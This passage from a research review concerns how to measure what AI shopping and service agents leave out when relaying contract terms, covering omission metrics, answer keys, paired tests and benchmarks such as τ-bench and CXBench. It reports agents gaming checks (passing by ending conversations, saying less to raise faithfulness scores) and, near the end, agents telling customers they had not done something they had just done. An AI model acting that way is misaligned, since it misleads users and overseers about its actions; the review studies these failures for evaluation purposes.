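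These rates probably overstate how often an agent would mislead a user. The judge had to fail an answer if it contained a condition that the annotators' answer lacked, or the reverse, so a model could fail for quoting a real exception that the annotators had left out. Nobody has checked this judge's verdicts against human ones. The gap between amounts and dates is more convincing than the overall rates because it appeared in all four models.

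Yadav and Gurugubelli also measured the direction of the errors. Their Risk Direction Index is the proportion of errors in which a model invented a condition minus the proportion in which it dropped one. GPT-5.2 scored +0.16 and the open model Qwen3-32B scored −0.20, although both got about 52% of clauses wrong. Qwen3-32B's errors would be worse for someone signing up for a fitness service, because dropping a real exit charge lets them sign up without knowing about it, while inventing one may put them off a good deal.

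Yadav and Gurugubelli had several copies of a smaller model challenge and defend each extraction. This reduced the number of invented clauses from 524 to 287, but left the number of real clauses with wrong content almost unchanged, at 641 compared with 642 before. Models seem to notice that a clause doesn't exist more easily than they notice that they have misread a real one.

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,800 questions about fees, interest and payments. The questions were based on 27 real credit card agreements, which averaged 8,830 words. The best of them came within 5% of the right number on about 79% of questions and within 0.2%, which is closer to what a borrower needs, on about 72%.

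Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that performed as well as any in the test. In 70% of them, the model had applied the wrong formula or rule, for example by using the interest rate for purchases on a cash advance. It had missed a condition such as a minimum fee in 54%, and had miscalculated in only 14% (an answer could have more than one fault). Questions that required a comparison, as in "2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater", had 74% lower odds of a correct answer. The test used calculations instead of summaries, but an agent has to do the same kind of calculation to tell a user what leaving after three months would cost.

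*Exclusions.* Questions about insurance policies can test whether a model makes an exclusion broader than it is in the contract. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) put nine questions about a real Chubb policy to several models, ten times each. The policy excluded injuries that arise from police service. One question was about an off-duty police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle, so the exclusion didn't apply. DeepSeek-R1 answered 81% of all questions correctly but got that one wrong every time. A model with a high average score can therefore still make the same error for every user in that position.

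The problem has persisted in newer models. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of decisions on insurance claims, GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged whether a contractual exclusion applied to an expense in 44% of the relevant property cases. The rate was almost the same among cases where the model made some error along the way but reached the right final decision, and checking only that decision would have missed those errors.

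*Rights stated too broadly.* *LegalDrill* (2026) treats overstated rights as a common enough error to train against. One of its instructions for generating training examples is to find a condition that limits a right and deliberately write an answer that ignores it, so that a smaller model can learn from the contrast.

*Redefined words.* *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) warns that models are more likely to misread a document that gives an ordinary term a special meaning. If the fitness contract defined a "month" as four weeks, the user would make 13 payments a year instead of 12, so "$30 a month" would come to $390 before the joining fee.

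Few of these tests involve a short message to a consumer who is about to buy something, so they are more useful for identifying which errors to look for than for estimating how often a shopping agent makes them.

### Overgeneralised summaries

Dropping a limit is also a common error when models summarise science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted three ways of broadening a result:

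- Removing a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- Moving from the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample seems to hold everywhere.
- Turning a description into a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with expert human summarisers on one set of medical articles, and the models had nearly five times the odds of stating a broad conclusion. When the prompt told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly twice those with a plain request.

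*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible cause: models may read a statement without a quantity, such as "the treatment reduces pain", more broadly than the writer meant. The comparison with contracts has limits, because changing the tense of a clause about fees matters little. Removing a quantity matters a great deal, since "members can pause" leaves out which members can pause and for how long.

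Newer models still overstate what their sources show. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write reports from them. A model judge rated how far each main conclusion went beyond the evidence in the cited documents. On one of the four sets of questions, the judge found material overstatement in 29% of the conclusions by GPT Luna 5.6, 52% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. When the judge marked a conclusion as materially overstated, a human rater agreed 62% of the time, so the true rates may be lower.

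Part of the explanation is that the systems rarely open the documents they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying otherwise on short extracts from search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence, material overstatement fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had much less effect. This may be why the request for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's study failed, although their models had the text and the instruction was less specific. An agent summarising a gym contract should therefore at least open the full document.

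A model can also answer a direct question correctly but fail to make the same point clear in its ordinary answers. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions that nobody had yet studied. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied when asked directly, but made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. When Zyskind instead assembled the answers from the model's separate judgements, the figure rose to 95%. A shopping agent could similarly answer fixed questions first, such as whether leaving early costs anything, and then build its message from those answers.

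### When every claim is true

Suppose the fitness agent deletes its false sentence and writes only, "Free for 7 days, then $30 a month." Both remaining claims are correct, so the score rises from 67% to 100% and the message passes even the strict rule. The user still doesn't know about the $50 joining fee, the minimum term or the exit charge. Someone who leaves after three payments would expect to pay $90 but would owe $275.

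A provider that trained its agent only to raise this score could therefore teach it to say less. Cheng and colleagues guard against the crudest form of this by disqualifying answers too vague to meet the request, such as a summary of wind power that calls it clean but says it "has some challenges too". But "$30 a month" isn't vague, and it looks like a complete answer to a question about price.

A summary can also mislead by copying the seller's tone, even if it adds no false claim. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) tested an assistant that answers questions about privacy policies and found problems in 60 of its 368 answers. Only five answers contained invented content. In twelve, the assistant left out relevant information unless the person asked for it, and in another twelve it repeated the policy's reassuring marketing language. A faithfulness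 check could pass most of those 24 answers because their content appears in the policy.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites research by Alessa and colleagues, who found that the framing and order of text from language models can shift purchase decisions. A model's choice of what to include may also be biased in one direction. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored summaries of clinical trials and found that the models tended to show the results in a favourable light, though this fault was milder than their unsupported claims. An agent summarising a gym contract could do the same, because the free week is at the top of the sales page and the exit charge is deep in the terms.

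One fix is to score what a reader would infer as well as what the message states. Most people would take "$30 a month" to be the whole price. If the checker adds "there are no other charges" to the list, the terms contradict it and the score drops back to two out of three. But testers would disagree about what readers infer, such as whether a message that mentions one fee implies that there are no others. Listing the contract's items and checking which ones the message conveys would reveal the missing $50 without that guesswork.

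## Measuring what an agent's summary leaves out

Before anyone can score omissions in an agent's summary, someone has to decide what the summary should have said. A tester can check a statement like "you can cancel any time" against the contract, but if the summary leaves out a joining fee, there is no statement about the fee to check.

Automatic judges struggle for the same reason. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. They had eight versions of a model judge score the notes against a transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When the error was a missing fact, the figure was 50% to 63%, against 50% for random guessing.

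A judge finds omissions more easily when it has something specific to look for. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed models an original text beside a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. Marking each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. A list of required items helps in a similar way when judging a contract summary, because it shows where gaps could be.

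### Building the answer key

The answer key lists the items a message should convey, with the correct value of each. For the fitness subscription, it starts with the six items that American, British and EU law support. The tester can copy the required facts from a statute that lists them, but experts have to decide which terms count when a statute asks only for "all material terms", as ROSCA does. Experts also have to add facts that no statute mentions but this user needs, such as the steps at the gym's entrance. Research on sellers' terms, such as *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025), which deals with unfavourable financial terms on shopping websites, could suggest more items.

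It helps to write each item as a question. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of how well models find clauses in commercial contracts, pairs each type of clause with a question, such as "What is the notice period required to terminate renewal?" The answer should come from the contract, not from a summary of it. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes of the kind that researchers often use as answer keys, and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The notes came from two collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. A gym's own "plan at a glance" page could be just as unreliable as an answer key.

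Fox and colleagues instead had a model extract the facts from each transcript without seeing the note, and had other models audit the list. On consultations the team had written itself, this method recovered 646 of 650 known facts. But the lists were longer than the ones people wrote. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), whose *FineSurE* method scores summaries against a list of key facts, think people are best suited to write the list because they understand the priorities in their field. For contracts, it makes sense for a model to draft a complete list and for people to cut it down, before either has seen the agent's message.

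Some items won't apply to every user. If the fitness company gives free trials only to new customers and the user is a former member, the key should omit the trial length and the cancellation deadline, which leaves four items. If a company doesn't impose one of the charges, the key should still include that item. For a rival gym that charges nothing for leaving early, the answer is "none". If the price depends on something the agent doesn't know, such as whether the user is a student, the correct answer states the condition and both prices.

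The seller may also have left information out. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for AI agents, points out that a page can comply with the FTC's fees rule by stating that tax is added at checkout, yet leave an agent unable to check whether the total fits the user's budget. The answer key should then read "tax extra, amount not stated", and an agent that reports this should get full credit.

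Experts will disagree about which items matter. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same facts, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Two models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading different facts. Where the graders still differed, the team used the lower grade. For a contract, that choice would raise the score of an agent that had left the item out, so it seems better to calculate the score under each view. If one expert wants the dispute clause in the key and another doesn't, the tester can publish both of the fitness message's scores, two out of seven (29%) and two out of six (33%).

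Records of experts' past work can partly replace expert panels. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used the records of 5,000 hospital admissions to train and test a model that predicts which sentences a clinician would include in a summary. For each new AI summary, their system takes the 100 most important sentences in the record and reports those that the summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked reported omissions for each of 25 patients, and an average of 5.6 out of ten were confirmed by at least one clinician. A similar model for contracts would need examples from people who explain terms to consumers for a living, because a model trained on sellers' summaries would learn to predict what sellers like to mention.

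### Relay recall

Relay recall is the share of required items that the agent conveyed correctly and in time:

relay recall = items conveyed correctly and in time ÷ required items that apply to the user

A weighted version gives important items more influence. If *w* is an item's weight, and *c* is 1 when the agent conveyed the item and 0 when it didn't, then:

weighted relay recall = sum of (*w* × *c*) ÷ sum of *w*

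The table scores the original message: "Free for 7 days, then $30 a month. You can cancel any time."

| Item | Correct answer | Conveyed? | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial length | 7 days free | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Monthly price | $30 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Joining fee | $50 when the trial ends | No | 2 | 0 |
| Minimum term | 12 months | No | 3 | 0 |
| Early-exit charge | Half of the remaining payments | No | 3 | 0 |
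| Trial-cancellation deadline | 24 hours before the trial ends | No | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 of 6 | 15 | 4 |

Relay recall is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, and the weighted score is 4 ÷ 15, or 27%. Deleting the false sentence would raise the message's faithfulness to 100% but leave both scores unchanged.

The weights are a judgement. Here the trial length gets the lowest weight because a user who doesn't know about a free week loses little. Weighting can separate agents that score the same on a plain count. An agent that conveys the trial length, the price and the joining fee scores 50% unweighted and 40% weighted. One that conveys the price, the minimum term and the exit charge also scores 50% unweighted, but 60% weighted. Because a provider could choose weights that suit its own agent, it should also publish the unweighted score.

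Some messages mention an item but leave out the part that matters. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* distinguishes omitting a detail from mentioning a topic without its specifics. Suppose the agent had replaced "You can cancel any time" with "There's a charge for leaving early". Half credit for the exit charge would raise the weighted score to 5.5 ÷ 15, or 37%. That seems fair, since the warning might prompt the user to ask how much the charge is. Half credit makes less sense for "remember to cancel in time", because the reminder is of little use without the date.

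Relay recall is similar to the completeness score in FineSurE, which is the number of key facts a summary conveys divided by the number on the list. In Song and colleagues' example, a summary that conveys three of four key facts scores 75%. Their score weights every fact equally and does not account for timing. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) proposes three automatic measures that compare an answer with a collection of reference documents and try to account for each fact's relevance. These measures help when nobody has written a list of key facts, but there is less reason to use a model to infer the list when the law supplies most of it.

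### Timing, prominence and length

To test timing, the tester records when the agent sent each message and compares that with the decision point, which for the fitness subscription is the end of day 6. If the agent sends its original message at sign-up and a reminder with the four missing items on day 5, relay recall is 33% at sign-up and 100% by the decision point. If the reminder arrives on day 7, relay recall is still 33% by the decision point. For a purchase with no trial or right to cancel, an agent that orders first and reports afterwards scores zero, regardless of what it reports.

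To measure prominence, the tester can record whether each item appears in the opening lines, further down or behind a link. An item behind a link should get no credit because few people open linked terms. Finding out whether users notice the other items requires tests with people.

Length matters because an agent could get perfect relay recall by pasting in all 5,000 words of the contract. FineSurE scores conciseness separately, as the share of a summary's sentences that convey a key fact. If six of the contract's 250 sentences contain the key items, the pasted version scores 2.4%. But the score also falls when an agent gives the key items first and adds useful detail below them.

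A better penalty may be to count only the items in the first 100 words, which take about 25 seconds to read. The 40-word message suggested earlier would still get credit for all six items, while the pasted contract would probably get none. The cutoff is arbitrary, and a mortgage summary needs more words than one for a gym membership, so the tester should set the cutoff for each type of purchase before running the test.

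### Omission rates in other fields

Some of the best counts of omissions come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) examined 450 notes that a model had written from 25 consultation transcripts under 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. By their count, the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) contained hallucinations.

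Those percentages understate the gap between the two problems, because omissions are measured as a share of what people said and hallucinations as a share of what the model wrote. On average, each note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations. The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). The 3.45% omission rate also doesn't imply a relay recall of 96.55%, because the transcripts contain many sentences that no note needs.

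One revised prompt, which among other changes told the model to write "unknown" where information was missing, reduced major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10. This gives some support for making an agent say "no exit charge" or "I couldn't find out" instead of staying silent. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note increased major omissions to 47. Listing facts may therefore be useful for checking a summary but not for writing one, although Zyskind got better answers by assembling them from a model's separate judgements.

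Other clinical studies find many omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. Lin and colleagues report 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. They also report that in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. That study rated the average error as having a low potential for harm. Omission rates of 3% of sentences and 47% of summaries could describe similar performance, so anyone who reports an omission rate should state the unit.

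Few studies have counted what agents leave out when they relay consumer terms. The privacy-policy assistant described earlier left out relevant information in about 3% of its answers. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* reports one case in which a person asked how the policy communicated something, and the assistant answered that the policy explained it "under the relevant sections". But these people asked specific questions. An agent asked only "is this a good deal?" has to choose the topics itself and may well omit more. No study appears to have published relay recall, or an equivalent measure, for shopping agents.

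### Checking messages against the key

The tester can use the key to ask a judge a closed question about each item, such as "Does this message tell the user that leaving early costs half of the remaining payments?" Fox and colleagues found that such questions work better than asking whether anything is missing. Their best ordinary scoring judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones, hardly better than guessing. A procedure that listed the facts and then checked each of them flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones, and a single prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

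Even the best of these methods missed most of the flawed notes. Contract messages should be easier to check, because the tester supplies the list of facts to check and a 40-word message has little text to search. The hardest clinical omissions to catch were facts that the note still mentioned in passing elsewhere. A contract message can raise the same problem. "$410 for the first year" includes the joining fee without revealing that there is one, so the tester needs a rule on whether that counts as disclosing the fee. It arguably shouldn't for a user who plans to leave early, because the fee is a larger part of what they will pay.

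Human reviewers also need the answer key. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted, whether omissions or false statements.

Asking a model judge which of two messages is more complete is a poor substitute for checking each item. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four model judges choose the better of two summaries, then choose again with the order swapped. The preferred summary changed in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge.

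### The paired test

Relay recall can give an agent credit by accident. An agent that ends every message with "an exit charge applies" could earn half credit for that item without reading the fitness contract. A paired test guards against this. The tester writes two versions of the terms that differ in one fact, gives each to the agent with the same request, and compares the messages. Here, one version sets an exit charge of half the remaining payments and the other has no exit charge.

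| Message when there is a charge | Message when there is no charge | What the pair indicates |
|---|---|---|
| States the charge | Says there is no charge | The message follows the terms |
| "An exit charge applies" | "An exit charge applies" | A stock warning, false in one version |
| Nothing about leaving | Nothing about leaving | An omission |
| "You can cancel any time" | "You can cancel any time" | A distortion where there is a charge |

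*TourMart* (2026), an audit of AI travel agents, gives another reason to compare pairs. In some of its tests, a Llama model playing the customer accepted every offer when given a plain factual disclosure. That acceptance rate means little on its own, so the audit recommends reporting the difference in acceptance rates between the original message and the factual one.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), which tests whether models notice legal flaws in contracts, offers a pattern for writing the two versions. It alters contracts in defined ways, one of which is to remove a consumer protection that the law requires. Removing a fact takes care, though, because a contract may state it more than once. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues edited, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact failed a later check. If a tester deletes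 the exit charge from page 9 but leaves it in the price table, the contract still states the charge and now contradicts itself.

The tester should then vary the conditions around the changed fact:

- Position: the charge appears at the start, in the middle or at the end of the terms.
- Wording: the contract calls it an "early termination fee", a "commitment balance" or "50% of fees outstanding".
- Request: the user asks for one sentence, a short paragraph or everything they should know.

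These make 27 combinations. Running each combination 20 times with each of the two versions of the terms produces 1,080 messages, which an automatic judge can check cheaply.

Evidence is mixed on how a passage's position in a document affects whether a summary includes it. *ARC* (2025) found that models' summaries of long legal cases covered the beginning and end better than the middle. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries of product reviews and news slightly favored the beginning. Newer models may be less sensitive to position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied where that document appeared. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points. But finding a clause on request is easier than deciding unprompted to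 mention it, so a test of summaries should still vary where the disclosure appears.

Wording needs a control, as a related method shows. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source but keep the summary fixed. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's words are under each version of the source:

effect = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the altered source

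If the summary states the exit charge, removing the charge from the source should make those words less likely, so the effect is large. If it never mentions the charge, the effect should be close to zero. The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it. They measured how often the method gave a summary without the fact a higher omission score than one with it. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over several alterations, the method scored 76% to 83% across four models, and the best text-only checker they compared it with scored 64%.

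But rewording the source without changing its meaning also altered the probabilities. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect from the result for a single alteration, the score fell to between 59% and 62%. A paired test of an agent should therefore include a third version of the terms that only rewords the clause. If the agent's account of the exit charge changes as often after a rewording as after a real change in the charge, the test has mostly measured noise.

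### Sample size and judges' errors

Suppose an agent summarises 100 contracts with exit charges, once normally and once in a single sentence. It mentions the charge in both summaries for 70 contracts, in neither for 8, only in the normal summary for 20 and only in the short one for 2. Asking for one sentence therefore reduces the share of charges conveyed from 90% to 72%. McNemar's test checks whether this difference could be due to chance, using only the 22 contracts where the two summaries differ. If the request made no difference, the charge in each of those contracts would be equally likely to appear in either summary, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would occur about once in 8,000 tests.

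If an agent never omits the exit charge in 300 independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its true omission rate is below about 1%. An agent that omitted the charge in 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing all 300 trials without an omission. At that rate, an agent that handled a million subscriptions would leave out the charge about 10,000 times.

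The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are ten runs on each of 30 contracts, and the agent always treats the same contract the same way, the tester effectively has 30 trials and the upper limit is about 9.5%. Fox and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole consultations instead of single notes when they calculated their margins of error. The tester could resample whole contracts.

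The judge's mistakes need a correction too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Let *a* be the share of conveyed items that the judge accepts and *r* the share of missing items that it rejects. Then:

estimated true score = (observed score + *r* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *r* − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of conveyed items, rejects 80% of missing ones, and reports a relay recall of 90%. The estimated true recall is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), which is 0.70 ÷ 0.75, or 93%. The reported score was too low because the agent conveyed most items, so the judge wrongly rejected more items than it wrongly accepted. For a poor agent, the reported score would be too high. An agent with a true relay recall of 33% would score 45%.

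The same judge is unsuitable for showing that omissions are rare. It would wrongly reject about 15 of 300 conveyed items, so a person would have to check every rejection. It would also miss a fifth of the real omissions, so if the person found none among the rejected items, the upper limit on the omission rate would be about 1.25% instead of 1%.

The estimates of *a* and *r* come from a human-labelled sample, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the 90% came from 1,000 items, and the judge's error rates from 100 conveyed items and 100 missing ones. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend then runs from about 88% to 100%. Most of that width comes from the 100 conveyed items, so labelling more of them would narrow it most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample to find out which kind to label more of.

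Using the same correction for a judge's errors on two agents can bias the comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one set of error rates across models without a specific justification, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. For example, a judge may recognise an exit charge more reliably in one agent's bulleted list than in another's paragraph. The first agent would then look more complete even if both had conveyed the same items.

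## Tests of whether service agents tell users what they need to know

A summary test gives the agent a document and scores one message. An agent that shops or manages an account can look up policies and records that the user can't see, and it exchanges several messages with the user before taking an action such as cancelling an order. A tester therefore has to check both whether the agent stated each fact and when the user learned it.

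Most published tests of this kind use customer-service agents, which work for the seller. A shopping agent works for the user, so it should have less reason to avoid mentioning a fee. But both have information the user needs before deciding, so the same methods can be used to test shopping agents, though the scores may not apply to them.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

The best-known of these tests, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), simulates an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see, and the customer can't see the agent's tool calls.

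In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, the customer prefers whichever saves more, but wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

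The text check looks for a short list of expected answers, which covers only what the customer asks about. If this customer hadn't asked about the savings, an agent could return the bottle without mentioning them and still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may not be sufficient, because an agent could issue a return without getting the customer's confirmation. For the fitness subscription, a check of the final database would test only whether the user has the membership they requested, so the agent that wrote "you can cancel any time" would pass.

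An agent can even pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ends the conversation immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged, and it does so even if the agent never explains the refusal.

People often disagree with τ-bench's scores. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the benchmark's customers. The participants judged 33% of the runs with a full score to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the failing runs to be successful. Their ratings can't replace an answer key, though, because a customer who never hears about a fee won't mark the agent down for omitting it.

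The successor test, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), lets the customer use tools as well, which helps separate errors of reasoning from errors of communication. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they worked alone. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the airline and retail scores still include a check on what the agent communicated.

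### What failed conversations were missing

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied this communication problem directly in *Thinking Is Not Telling*. They started with the "think" tool, a private notepad that some developers give their agents. When they required five models to use it before every step in three test environments, the success rate fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and environment. GPT-4.1's chance of completing the same retail task in both of two attempts fell from 63% to 52%.

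One conversation suggests why. A customer wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose from an order that hadn't shipped. The shop's policy allowed the agent to cancel only the whole order. An agent without the notepad told the customer this, and the customer decided not to cancel. The agent with the notepad planned its next steps privately, then asked the customer only to confirm the details and the reason for cancelling. The customer confirmed without knowing that the rest of the order would be cancelled too.

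Li and colleagues defined five categories of information that a customer may need before deciding. The examples in the table apply them to the fitness subscription.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State correction | Corrects a false belief the user has expressed | "This isn't a monthly contract. It runs for 12 months." |
| Option | Sets out the available choices | "You can cancel during the trial or join for a year." |
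| Constraint | States a rule or limit the user probably doesn't know | "You have to cancel 24 hours before the trial ends." |
| Consequence | States what will follow from the decision | "Leaving after three payments costs $135." |
| Proactive retrieval | Gives useful facts the agent looked up without being asked | "The gym's only entrance has steps." |

GPT-4.1 labelled each of the agents' messages. To mark a category as present, it had to copy the exact words that supported the label; otherwise it had to mark the category as absent. It didn't see the agents' private notes or tool calls, so it couldn't give credit for facts that the agents had found but not passed on. When the team ran the labelling twice, agreement on constraints (kappa) was 0.87 with this rule and 0.71 without it. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but GPT-4.1 could have made the same mistakes both times.

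The labels alone don't identify omissions, because a message can lack a constraint simply because none applied. Li and colleagues therefore compared failed runs with successful runs of the same task:

1. They matched a failed run by an agent with the notepad to a successful run by an agent without it.
2. In the failed run, they found the agent's first change to the database and the last point before it at which the customer had a decision to make.
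3. A model rewrote the agent's message at that point, adding information that was in the successful run but missing from the failed one.
4. They restarted the conversation from the rewritten message, with the same agent and simulated customer.

They did this for 214 pairs of runs by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. For comparison, they also tried lengthening the message without adding facts, adding material from the agent's own notes, and adding material from the notes of a successful agent with the notepad.

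| Addition to the message | First action corrected | Final outcome corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed agent's own notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Missing information from a successful run | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Notes from a successful run with the notepad | 16.4% | 25.6% |

The first column of results counts only pairs in which the agent's original first action was wrong. The published rates imply 159 such pairs, so adding the missing information corrected about 19 first actions, and adding length corrected about 10. The final outcome covers all 214 pairs and shows almost no difference, with about 43 outcomes corrected by the missing information and about 41 by added length.

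This is reasonable evidence that telling the customer more can change what the agent does next, but weak evidence that it makes the task succeed, since the agent can still go wrong later. Some runs probably recovered by luck, because the simulated customer's replies vary. The comparison doesn't include a rerun with the message unchanged, which would have shown how many runs recover that way. Results also differed by setting. In DeepSeek's retail runs, adding the missing information to the message corrected 11.6% of final outcomes, and adding length corrected 25.9%.

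The failed runs most often lacked state corrections and constraints. Li and colleagues tried to fix this by telling the agent in its prompt to "disclose as much information as possible". With the notepad, GPT-4o's overall success rate rose from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek's from 59.2% to 62.6%. Without the notepad, GPT-4o's rate rose from 57.8% to 60.6% and DeepSeek's barely changed. A different prompt, which told GPT-4o to plan its next step, did nearly as well at 60.0%.

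These gains are in completed tasks, so they don't show how much better informed the customers were. An agent that followed the instruction literally might also recite a whole contract, so a prompt for a shopping agent should name the items the agent must report.

Because the team selected pairs in which one agent had failed, the results can't show how often agents omit something important in ordinary use. The two models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may communicate better. The rules were also shop and airline policies rather than statutory disclosures. The test can often detect when an agent ignores a cancellation policy, because the final database is wrong, but if an agent doesn't mention a joining fee, the purchase still goes through exactly as the user requested, so the test wouldn't detect the omission.

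### Newer tests of disclosure before acting

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing legal disclosures. It uses 53 "rule cards", each linking a cited requirement to the evidence a conversation should contain. In one task, a cash machine gives a customer $60 but debits $100. Under US rules on electronic payments, a bank that requires written confirmation of a phone complaint must tell the customer so during the call and give the address to send it to. An agent can file the dispute correctly without doing either.

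Seven models each attempted 120 tasks in banking, insurance and four other fields. They reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but did so while following every rule in only 13.8%. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%.

These figures include failures other than missed disclosures. Some rules concern the order of internal steps, and agents broke one of these, which comes from insurers' workflows rather than the law, in 47 of the 466 runs that got the right result the wrong way. A single minor failure also fails the whole run. The model judge was sometimes too lenient. An expert who reviewed a sample of runs rejected 10 of the 33 that the judge approved. Software engineers, not lawyers, checked how the team had translated the regulations.

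*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested a rule that is stricter than most disclosure laws. In a simulated bank, the agent had to wait until the customer stated the correct APR before starting a loan application, so the rule checked what the customer knew. In three of five software set-ups, four open models followed the rule in every case. They handled 98% of cases correctly when the prompt also contained a long customer history, and 88% when they had to search for the bank's policy. Agents can evidently follow a disclosure rule that is in their instructions, but a shopping agent's instructions may not include one.

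The models did much worse with dates. When a customer wanted to withdraw from a loan, which the bank allowed for 14 days, they handled only 67% to 71% of cases correctly. An agent has to count days in a similar way to tell a gym member the last day to cancel a trial.

Huyut's results also show that testers can't rely on the conversation to learn what an agent did. In 26% of the 287 runs in which an agent broke a rule, it told the customer it hadn't done something it had just done. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal, then said that the deadline had passed and it couldn't help. The customer's scripted second message assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged this reply, so the exact rate is uncertain.

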